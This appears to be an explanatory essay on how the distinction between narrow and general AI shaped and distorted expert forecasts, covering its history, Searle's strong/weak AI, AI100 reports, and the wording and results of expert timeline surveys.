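# Narrow and general AI: how the distinction shaped and distorted forecasts of AI capabilities

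## What do "narrow AI" and "general AI" mean, and where did the pair come from?

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence for one task or a small set of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a single system able to do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do. There is no official definition, and researchers have proposed a range of tests. MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists several in *What is AGI?* (2013). To pass one of them, a robot must enrol at a university, take classes and earn a degree. Nils Nilsson, one of the early AI researchers, proposed a harder one, the employment test, which machines pass if they can do the jobs that people do for a living. Most people have used "general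 AI" to mean something like a machine that could learn any office job the way a new employee does, such as payroll one month and contract law the next.

People who predict the future of AI have long used some version of the contrast between narrow and general AI. Some predictions concerned a single skill, such as chess, while others concerned a machine with all the skills. Surveys and forecasting platforms later wrote their questions in those terms. Large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, did not fit this division because they could follow instructions for many tasks before they could do those tasks reliably. How far the contrast misled forecasters depends partly on what the two terms meant to the people who introduced them.

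### The founders' aim and the turn to single tasks

The researchers who named the field wanted general ability from the start. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) outlined a two-month, ten-man study based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They hoped to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

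The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the name "artificial intelligence" a marketing term. On her account, the four proposers needed a label for a set of diverse problems that would appeal to a funder and distinguish their work from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. The proposal's list of topics gives this reading some support, since programming computers to use language, networks of artificial neurons and measuring the difficulty of a calculation have little in common. But the proposal also guesses that "a truly intelligent machine" would improve itself, which is an odd thing to include if the proposers had only a bundle of projects in mind. The 1955 proposal therefore contained both a general ambition and a set of separate projects, and the projects were much easier to carry out.

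Some early projects did aim for general intelligence. The General Problem Solver took a goal and broke it into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each. It solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and sums in which letters stand for digits. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, deny that these were general problems, because the program learned nothing. In Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which began in the mid-1980s, trained staff typed common-sense knowledge into a database in formal logic. The project produced a useful database but, in Pennachin and Goertzel's judgement, drifted away from general intelligence.

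According to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that Wang still updates, mainstream researchers turned to particular domains and special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. Minsky, a co-author of the 1955 proposal, complained in an interview that opens the book *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

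### Searle's strong and weak AI

The older terms "strong" and "weak" AI draw a different distinction from "general" and "narrow" AI, though the two pairs look similar. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things.

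Searle argued against the strong view by imagining himself in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching some symbols to others. People outside send in a story and questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and hands back symbols that a native speaker would accept as good answers, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still understand no Chinese.

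The outcome of that argument has no bearing on breadth. Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a customer who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his hamburger. The program was very narrow, yet the strong claim applied to it. Conversely, if Searle is right, a machine could do every job in the economy without understanding any of them. A forecast of what machines will be able to do can leave his question open, since the man in the room gives the right answers whichever side is right.

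### How the two terms came into use

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appears in a paper about arms races. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could destabilise relations between armed states. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, set three conditions for advanced artificial general intelligence: a system must at least match the brain's speed and complexity, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be able to replace a human mind in nearly any industrial or military work. He added that such systems need not be conscious, which sets his definition well apart from Searle's. He also doubted that they would closely resemble people, and expected AI to develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". Most later users of the phrase dropped this caution.

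The term spread through Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who came to it separately, rather than through Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a less provocative title than their working one, "Real AI". Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm but found nothing better. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The book came out in November 2006.

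The origin of "narrow AI" is less clear. Goertzel (2007) thought he had picked the term up from one of the books of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who, he said, was then contrasting it with "strong AI". Goertzel and Pennachin kept "narrow" but rejected "strong", because Searle had already given that word a meaning and because its opposite, "weak", seemed an unfair description of a program that played chess as well as Deep Blue.

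The people who popularized the word "narrow" thought the field had gone wrong, and they questioned how much narrow programs contributed to general AI. Goertzel said in 2007 that people in the 1960s had expected programs like Deep Blue to be big steps toward machines that could think. After four or five decades of work in the field, he had concluded that such programs were useful tools and taught researchers something, but were not stepping stones to general AI. Pennachin and Goertzel made the milder claim that solving narrow problems helps somewhat, though less than most researchers believe, because the best way to build one ability in isolation often differs from the best way to build it into a whole mind.

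This claim matters more to a forecaster than the label does. If it holds, chess programs and self-driving cars can improve for years without giving much evidence about when general AI will come. The two men who made the claim were building a rival system, and they based it on their reading of the field's history, not on any measurement. Their reading was reasonable in 2007, since Deep Blue had not led toward general AI. But it gave no way to tell in advance whether a new system with a single task, such as predicting the next word of a text, would do so.

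### Three differences inside one pair

Gubrud's definition and most of its successors combine several requirements. These concern breadth (how many kinds of task a system can do), level (how well it performs compared with a beginner, an expert or the best person alive) and learning (whether it can pick up tasks that nobody prepared it for). Writers have shifted between these without much notice. In 2007 Goertzel contrasted Deep Blue with general AI in terms of learning. His general machine could learn a game from examples and work out the rules by itself, as a person moving to a new country works out the language and customs. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, likewise equated generality with adaptability, on a scale that runs from hard-wired responses through the flexibility of a dog to human learning. Nilsson's employment test is about breadth and level, and a machine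 could pass it with thousands of separately programmed skills. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, require both breadth and the ability to generalize to fundamentally new areas.

Some writers have distinguished generality from intelligence. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed a mathematical measure of a system's "degree of generality", separate from its intelligence, so that "general" and "narrow" could have exact meanings. The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but could barely form a sentence.

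Four examples show how far the three properties can come apart.

| System | Breadth of tasks | Level of performance | Ability to learn new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Far above any person | None |
| Deep Blue (1997) | Chess | Beat the world champion | None; another game needs another program |
| A child of five | Wide: speech, movement, games, other people | Below adults at nearly everything | Very high, given years of experience |
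| GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model (2026) | Very wide | Uneven: expert at many tasks, weaker at others | High within a session; depends on the set-up |

Nilsson's test gives the wrong answer for children, because no five-year-old could hold a job, yet everybody agrees that children will turn out generally intelligent. Wang and Goertzel avoid this problem by defining AGI by its potential. Wang's introduction quotes them as asking only that a system could come to solve any problem, given the proper experience. This definition fits the child, but it is much harder to use in a forecast, because nobody can observe potential on a given date.

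Language models are also hard to classify because how well they seem to learn can depend on how much of their reasoning they can carry forward. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the goal in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, sets a different standard. He holds that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and learned better from it. People who disagree about whether general AI has arrived are often using different standards.

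The three properties mostly occur together in human adults, which is probably why one word seemed enough. Someone who can do an accountant's work can also cook, argue and drive, and could retrain for another job, so seeing one of these abilities in a person is good evidence of the others. That inference fails in both directions for machines.

### What a capability forecast consists of

A complete forecast about AI capabilities includes an event, a date or probability, and a rule for deciding whether the event happened, which forecasters call the resolution criteria. Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do (quoted in Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*). His prediction had an event and a date, 1985, but no resolution criteria. He did not say whether one machine had to do all the work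 or a different machine could do each job, how well, at what cost, or who would judge. This made no difference in 1985, since machines failed on every reading, but such omissions start to matter when machines get close to doing what was predicted.

Even a forecast about a narrow task needs a rule for what counts as success. On 10 February 1996, Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov under regular time controls, the first such win by a machine over a reigning world champion, but it lost the match by four points to two. It won the rematch in May 1997. The forecast "a computer will beat the world chess champion by the end of 1996" was therefore true if one game counts and false if only a match does. One added line would remove that ambiguity, but a forecast of general AI has to specify how broad and capable the system must be and how quickly it must learn, and each choice can move the date by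 years.

A forecast of when an event will happen can be described by a curve, F(t), the probability the forecaster gives to the event having happened by the end of year t. A question can fix the year and ask for the probability, such as F(2040), or fix the probability and ask for the year. The probability is most often set at 50%, and the answer is then the forecaster's median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone with a median of 2045 may also think there is a 10% chance of the event by 2030 and a 25% chance that it takes until after 2100. If the event came in 2030, that alone would not show whether the forecaster had judged badly or a one-in-ten chance had come up, but a long run of such surprises could.

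A group's median forecast is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Suppose five people give 2032, 2038, 2045, 2070 and 2150 as their 50% years. The median is 2045, but the one very late answer raises the average to 2067. If the last person had answered "never", there would be no average, but the median would still be 2045. Forecasters prefer the median because extreme answers affect it less. However, a single year doesn't show the spread, which here is more than a century between the earliest and latest answers.

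The median of 2045 also doesn't show whether the five respondents answered the same question. If two of them take "general AI" to mean a system that performs well across most jobs, and three take it to mean a system that can learn any job as a person would, 2045 is the median of dates for two different events.

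## How did experts use the distinction in predictions before large language models?

Before large language models, experts used the terms "narrow" and "general" AI mostly to judge whether a new success brought general AI any closer. When a program won at Go or learned to read X-rays, many said it did not, because the program was narrow. Many also believed that no narrow program could solve certain problems, above all understanding language, so machines would solve them only when general AI arrived. Some forecasters took skill at one task as a sign that machines would soon take over a whole job. Good evidence supported each of these views at the time, and the same person could hold more than one.

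### Successes that did not count

The Obama White House's October 2016 policy report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, gave narrow AI's successes little weight in judging how close general AI was. According to the translation-industry site Slator, the report said narrow AI had made "remarkable progress" in areas such as strategy games, translation and self-driving vehicles, but general AI was at least decades away. The report defined general AI as a system whose behaviour is at least as intelligent as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. It concluded that worries about superintelligent machines should have "little impact on current policy", as quoted in Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016).

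The White House reasoned that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, so nobody could extend one narrow system into a general one. Still, in a follow-up report that December, it predicted that over the next 20 years machines would "reach and exceed human performance on more and more tasks". But it defined general AI only by performance across tasks, so a growing list of successes would at some point amount to general AI. Neither report offered a way to tell how close the field was to that point.

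A panel of seventeen specialists had reached much the same view a month earlier in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). They wrote it for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that recruits a new panel every five years to assess the field. The panel found that no "general purpose" AI existed and that each application took years of focused research and its own careful construction. It also noted that engineers could apply deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to a wide range of pattern-recognition problems. The panel based its conclusion on the specialised products, even though the method behind them was spreading.

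That was a sensible reading in 2016. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March of that year, could only play Go. But "each application needs its own methods" described how engineers worked at the time, and forecasters treated it as though it would hold for decades.

A few people objected at the time. The White House had reported that many people compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, thought the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons. He suspected that officials knew they were understating AI's impact and did not want to alarm the public. His comparison is about how large the change would be, not when it would come, so it does not show that general AI was closer than the White House believed.

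Researchers had complained for decades about the discounting of AI achievements, which they called the "AI effect". Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of the field, that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that this was not thinking. *Defining AI*, a chapter of the panel's AI100 report (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), cited her book and observed that people stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it.

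The critics in McCorduck's story were often right about the label. Chess turned out to need fast search and a good way of scoring positions, which was a real discovery about chess. But a narrow success can still be evidence about when general AI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and each new success is 1.1 times as likely if general AI is that close as it is otherwise. One success raises the chance to about 11%, a change that is easy to ignore. Twenty independent successes multiply the odds by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, and raise the chance to about 43%. The proper figure would be lower because many successes come from the same method and so aren't independent. But a forecaster who gives each success no weight will still be at 10% after a hundred of them.

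### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and sat on the 2016 panel, distrusted the surveys of AI researchers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had relied on in his book *Superintelligence*, so he surveyed senior researchers himself. He asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main scientific society in the field, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 people who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

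Etzioni took this to mean that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon, but the poll supports a weaker conclusion. He used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, which requires far more than general AI does. A fellow who expected general AI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2045 would have chosen "more than 25 years", as would one who expected neither before 2400.

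Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that he had not addressed the argument that made the book influential, which concerned what superintelligent machines might do. AI Impacts records that Russell had answered "more than 25 years". He was one of the best-known people worried about the risk, so choosing a late date did not mean that someone was unconcerned.

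Etzioni explained his own view to Inverse, an online magazine, saying that programmers would have to find a way to turn "narrow, highly engineered systems" like those for *Jeopardy!* and Go into a single system that worked across many tasks. The article cited the eighth-grade science test, a fairly broad exam that AI systems then routinely failed. The test was a better yardstick than most because it was broader than one game but narrower than everything a person can do. In 2019 Aristo, a program from Etzioni's own institute, scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions of New York's eighth-grade science exam, excluding those with diagrams. Much of its improvement came from language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and very little from engineering for the exam.

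### Problems that seemed to need a whole mind

Researchers who discounted chess still thought that success at certain other problems would demonstrate general intelligence. They called a problem AI-complete if only a machine with general intelligence could solve it. The term imitates "NP-complete", which describes a family of hard problems so closely linked that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. The 1991 edition of the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, described AI-complete problems as "just too hard" and gave two examples: seeing as well as a person, and understanding and speaking a language as well as a person.

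In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that a good translating machine would need an encyclopedia of everything people know about the world, which he dismissed as a fantasy. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that "pen" here means a playpen because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens, but no dictionary or rule of grammar contains that fact. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reasoned similarly about chess in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He guessed that any program able to beat every human player would be generally intelligent and able to do other things too. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved him wrong when it beat the world champion in 1997.

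Calling a problem AI-complete puts a limit on any forecast about it. Write F_L(t) for the probability that machines handle language as well as people do by the end of year t, and F_G(t) for the probability that general AI exists by then. If nobody can have the former without the latter, then

F_L(t) ≤ F_G(t) for every year t.

Someone who believed that human-level language was AI-complete, meaning that it required general AI, and who gave general AI a 10% chance by 2025 could not consistently give human-level language more than 10% by that year. Since nearly everyone expected general AI late, they expected human-level language late too. When language skills improve ahead of schedule, a forecaster can raise the estimate for general AI or conclude that human-level language was not AI-complete.

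Most people came to treat translation as a narrow task without saying so. Google introduced a neural translation system in 2016 and, as Slator noted, described its output as "nearly indistinguishable" from human work. The same year, the White House listed translation as narrow AI, alongside board games, although Bar-Hillel had thought it would require something close to universal knowledge. This classification has a fair defence, since the 2016 systems still made exactly the kind of mistakes he described and nobody had matched a good human translator on hard texts. But that means translation was still unsolved and should not have been on a list of narrow tasks.

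Bar-Hillel was right that understanding language requires knowledge of almost everything. Decades of failed attempts to write that knowledge down by hand, including Cyc, made pessimism about machines understanding language reasonable. The weak point in this pessimism was the further assumption that a machine could acquire broad knowledge only along with the rest of human ability, including planning, reliability and physical skill. In 1991 no machine had shown that broad knowledge was possible without those other abilities.

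### From one task to a whole job

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this prediction as "Radiologists obsolete" and marks it as missed. According to an August 2026 report on the profession, summarized in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), AI has changed radiologists' work but has not replaced them.

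Hinton's remark contained a forecast about a task and a recommendation about a job, and the forecast held up better. In January 2020 a Google team reported in *Nature* that its system had outperformed all six radiologists in a test on reading mammograms. That was well within his five years, although the test covered only one kind of image and one disease. For his advice to stop training radiologists to be sound, AI would have had to do much more, because radiologists also decide which scan to order, compare images with a patient's history, carry out procedures and talk to other doctors. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He still thought he had been right about the direction but wrong about the timing.

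Suppose a job consists of twenty tasks, and for each one there is a 90% chance that a machine can do it by a given year. If the tasks are independent, the chance that machines can do all twenty is 0.9²⁰, about 12%. If a single advance would deal with all of them at once, the chance is 90%. A forecaster who applies the prediction for one task to the whole job is assuming such an advance, which amounts to assuming a general system. In 2016, medical AI consisted of separate programs for separate findings, so treating the tasks as independent was much closer to the truth.

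Early forecasts about self-driving cars had the same fault, and some came from people who were very cautious about general AI. The AI100 panel that found no general-purpose AI wrote in the same overview that autonomous transport "will soon be commonplace". It expected city-dwellers to own fewer cars and live further from work, and traffic jams and parking problems to become obsolete. Companies made more specific forecasts. In 2016 Ford promised a fully autonomous car for ride-hailing fleets by 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Neither company met its deadline.

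These forecasters had grounds for optimism. By 2016 Google's cars had driven well over a million miles on public roads and could already stay in lane, stop for lights and avoid other vehicles. Most driving is routine, but a car without a driver also has to handle rare cases, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla had promised a hands-off trip across the United States by the end of 2017, wrote in 2021 that self-driving required solving a large part of real-world AI and that he had not expected it to be so hard. Driving was harder than a narrow task, but Musk overstated the difficulty, since Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of greater Phoenix in 2020 without general AI.

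In a 2017 essay on mistakes in AI prediction, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had sat on the same AI100 panel, criticized such forecasts for confusing performance with competence. He explained that people judge machines as they judge one another. If a person can say that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, we assume the person also knows what shape a Frisbee is and roughly how far one can throw it. A program that labels the photograph may have none of this knowledge.

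He then made predictions that others could check. On 1 January 2018 he published a list about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, giving each event a date by which it would happen or before which it would not, and promised to review the list every year until 2050. His dates for driverless cars were much later than the carmakers' and have so far been more accurate. For AI, he predicted that a system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse would come no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seemed as intelligent and attentive as a dog no earlier than 2048. A robot that understood people as a six-year-old does would not come in his lifetime. This sequence may yet prove right about robots, but it was a poor guide to what came next, because language models wrote essays and computer programs before anyone had built the mouse-level system.

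### Other routes to general AI

Three writers questioned the picture in which a long run of narrow programs ends with one general machine. Their alternatives contradicted one another.

The economist Robin Hanson tried to estimate the time to human-level AI by combining progress across narrow subfields. For several years he asked AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the past twenty years. About a dozen answered, and in 2012 he reported that the typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that pace, the whole path to human-level ability would take 200 to 400 years.

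Hanson's sample was tiny, but he asked people about work they knew at first hand, and he counted success in any subfield as progress. His method assumed that the pace of progress would stay constant and that subfields would advance separately. Large language models broke both assumptions by improving translation, question answering and programming together.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had argued against Hanson since they debated in blog posts in 2008. He thought that general intelligence might depend on a few deep ideas. One project could then find them and build a system that went from unimpressive to superhuman quickly, partly by improving its own design. On this view, slow average progress across subfields is weak evidence of when such a system would arrive. Hanson replied that useful minds contain many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which no single project could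 assemble ahead of everyone else.

They disagreed again in October 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's program that learned Go without studying any human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky thought this showed how far a simple design could go in a short time. Hanson saw one more specialised tool, built for a game with clear rules and perfect feedback, and little evidence about general ability. Each interpreted the result according to what he already believed about how intelligence works. Language models later supported part of each view. A simple design did acquire a very wide range of skills, as Yudkowsky would have guessed, but it did so over several years and at several competing companies, which fits Hanson's view better.

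Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that companies would build many specialised AI services rather than one general machine, and would gradually automate the research that produced them. Once the services included one for creating new services, the collection could take on any task that a general AI could, although no single system in it would have general ability or goals of its own. Translation was one of his examples. A very good translator might need broad knowledge of the world, as Bar-Hillel had said, and still only translate.

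Drexler distinguished what an economy's machines can do together from what any one of them can do, a difference that the usual definitions of general AI had mostly ignored. For forecasters, this means that the effects of general AI could arrive without any single system meeting the definition. He seems to have been wrong to expect that developers would most likely build each service separately, since they found it easier to train one broad model and direct it to many tasks. His account of how the parts would work together has proved more accurate, because companies now commonly assign different pieces of a job to different AI agents.

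### The AI100 reports of 2016, 2021 and 2026

Readers can use AI100 to compare expert language over a decade. In Axios' *When AI breaks bad* (2021), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher on AI100's standing committee, compared AI100 to the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science. The people who set up the 2016 report hoped that later readers would learn from both its failed and its successful predictions.

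In 2016 the panel used the phrase "general purpose", in quotation marks, for something that did not exist. Its report had chapters on areas of life such as transport, healthcare and education, which suited a world of separate applications. The panel also wrote that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and were probably not even possible. The second claim was about what could ever be built, so the panel's observation that current systems were specialised could not support it.

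AI100 gave the 2021 panel a different format, a set of twelve "standing questions" that later panels could answer again. One of them was about the prospects for *more general* AI, and the word "more" allowed a panel to record progress without deciding whether a threshold had been crossed. The panel answered that every leading application was still narrow AI and that the field remained far from full generality, but it saw important progress in systems that learned without labelled examples and carried skills from one task to another. Stanford HAI's announcement, *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), described a "critical turning point" and listed language processing first among the advances. The panel had identified the right developments but still classified them as narrow AI, more than a year after the release of GPT-3, a language model that could attempt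 many tasks from a few examples.

By November 2026 the phrase no longer appeared in scare quotes. Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford professor who chaired the third panel, said that since 2021 "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone from speculation to everyday reality (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). He was describing the breadth of tools that millions of people use for many purposes, and on breadth the contrast with 2016 is complete. He did not claim that the tools match a person at every task.

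The 2026 panel also looked back at the forecasts. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve main conclusions. One is that AI is already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, which people had believed to be beyond its reach. Another is that even five years ago, few people predicted where AI would be today. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), which announced a talk by Wooldridge that month, he would ask why insiders in the field had underestimated how far scaling the transformer, the neural network design behind the language models, would take them. In 2021 those insiders were working with the transformer every day, and their panel had praised its results.

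## How did surveys build the distinction into their questions, and what did the wording do to the answers?

To ask hundreds of experts when general AI will arrive, survey designers must first describe it in a sentence or two that all the experts will read the same way. Since 2012 the designers of the main surveys have called the event high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they have not all defined it the same way. Changes in the description, or in the form of the answer, have moved the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey, randomly chosen groups of AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two nearly identical events.

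### "Most human professions"

Early pollsters described the AI they were asking about in different ways. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence, and the most common answer was more than fifty years. In 2006 the organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College, held fifty years after AI's founding workshop there, borrowed the language of the workshop's 1955 proposal and asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 41% chose more than fifty years and 41% chose never.

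In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence when machines would reach several milestones. The group gave even odds that a machine would pass a third-grade school exam by 2030, pass the Turing test (hold a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's) by 2040, and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The forecast date for human-level intelligence therefore varied by up to fifteen years, depending on which of these abilities defined it.

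Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, collected these earlier results and reported a larger poll they ran in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the phrase "artificial general intelligence" because it would have tied the questionnaire to one camp in the field, and "human-level" because it tended to provoke resistance. Instead they coined the name HLMI for a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The definition covers breadth and level of ability but leaves out learning, so a machine with a separate program for each profession would count.

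Even this plain sentence was unclear. One expert wrote back that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", which can mean most kinds of profession or the professions that most workers have. A machine that could drive, sell, clean, cook and do office work might cover a large share of all workers but still fail at the great majority of professions on a list.

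Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. The median answers for the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The 50% date depends a lot on who replied. The largest group, with 72 replies, came from two conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence and its impacts, and its median was 2040. The other groups were people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek AI association and highly cited AI researchers, and their medians fell between 2048 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom reported all of these figures, but people usually quote the combined date of 2040.

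Only 4% of respondents said HLMI would never reach a 50% chance, compared with the 41% who had answered "never" at Dartmouth. The difference in audiences may explain part of the gap. But a researcher can easily believe that machines will do most jobs and still doubt that they will ever simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The second idea sounds closer to the claim that Searle attacked.

### "Every task"

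AI Impacts, the research project that documented Etzioni's poll, began its own series of surveys in 2016 under Katja Grace. It wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. It repeated the survey with nearly identical questions in 2022, when 738 replied, and in 2023, when it added four more publication venues and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the three rounds.

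These surveys kept the name HLMI but redefined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. The definition went from "most" professions to "every" task, and from matching a typical person to beating human workers on both quality and cost.

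Müller and Bostrom asked about *one* machine that could do most professions, while the later AI Impacts definition refers to "machines". The later definition is stricter in that the machines must cover every task, but no single machine has to be general, although general AI usually means a single system. A collection of specialised services like the one Drexler describes could therefore meet it.

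A date for HLMI means little without the definition behind it. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Müller and Bostrom together with the 2022 AI Impacts survey as surveys about AGI milestones, then gives 2047 as the date for HLMI. That date uses the "every task" definition, so comparing it with Müller and Bostrom's 2040 would mean comparing forecasts of two different events.

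The AI Impacts surveys include a second version of the question, about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when that is true of all occupations. The same exceptions for juries and adoption apply.

| Survey, by year run | Respondents | Most professions | Every task | Every occupation |
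|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 | not asked | not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | not asked | 2061 | 2138 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | not asked | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | not asked | 2047 | 2116 |

Each date is the year by which the group gave the event a 50% chance, but the surveyors calculated it differently. Müller and Bostrom took the median respondent's year. AI Impacts asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to them, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

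The choice between averages and medians can matter a lot when experts disagree. Suppose five people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 80% and 95%. The average is about 38%, while the median, or middle answer, is 10%. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that using medians would change the combined curve considerably. He had very low confidence that this would be an improvement, but he was much surer that reports should show the range of answers.

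The "every task" date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, a period that included AlphaGo's victory and the first large language models. In the fourteen months to the autumn of 2023, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, it came forward thirteen years, and the "every occupation" date came forward 48 years. Forecasts for particular tasks changed far less. Grace and colleagues found that, for the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date came forward by one year on average, and eleven of the dates moved later.

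Researchers already expected many of those tasks within a decade, so those dates had less room to move earlier. Even so, researchers seem to have changed their minds about general ability far more than about the individual tasks. They may have concluded that one kind of system would handle many tasks at once, which separate dates for each task would not show.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and received answers from 1,580 researchers. It summed up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" in the subtitle of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was still about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

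### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

A machine workforce that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. Write F_T(t) for the probability that machines can do every task by the end of year t, and F_O(t) for the probability that they can do every occupation. Then

F_T(t) ≤ F_O(t) for every year t.

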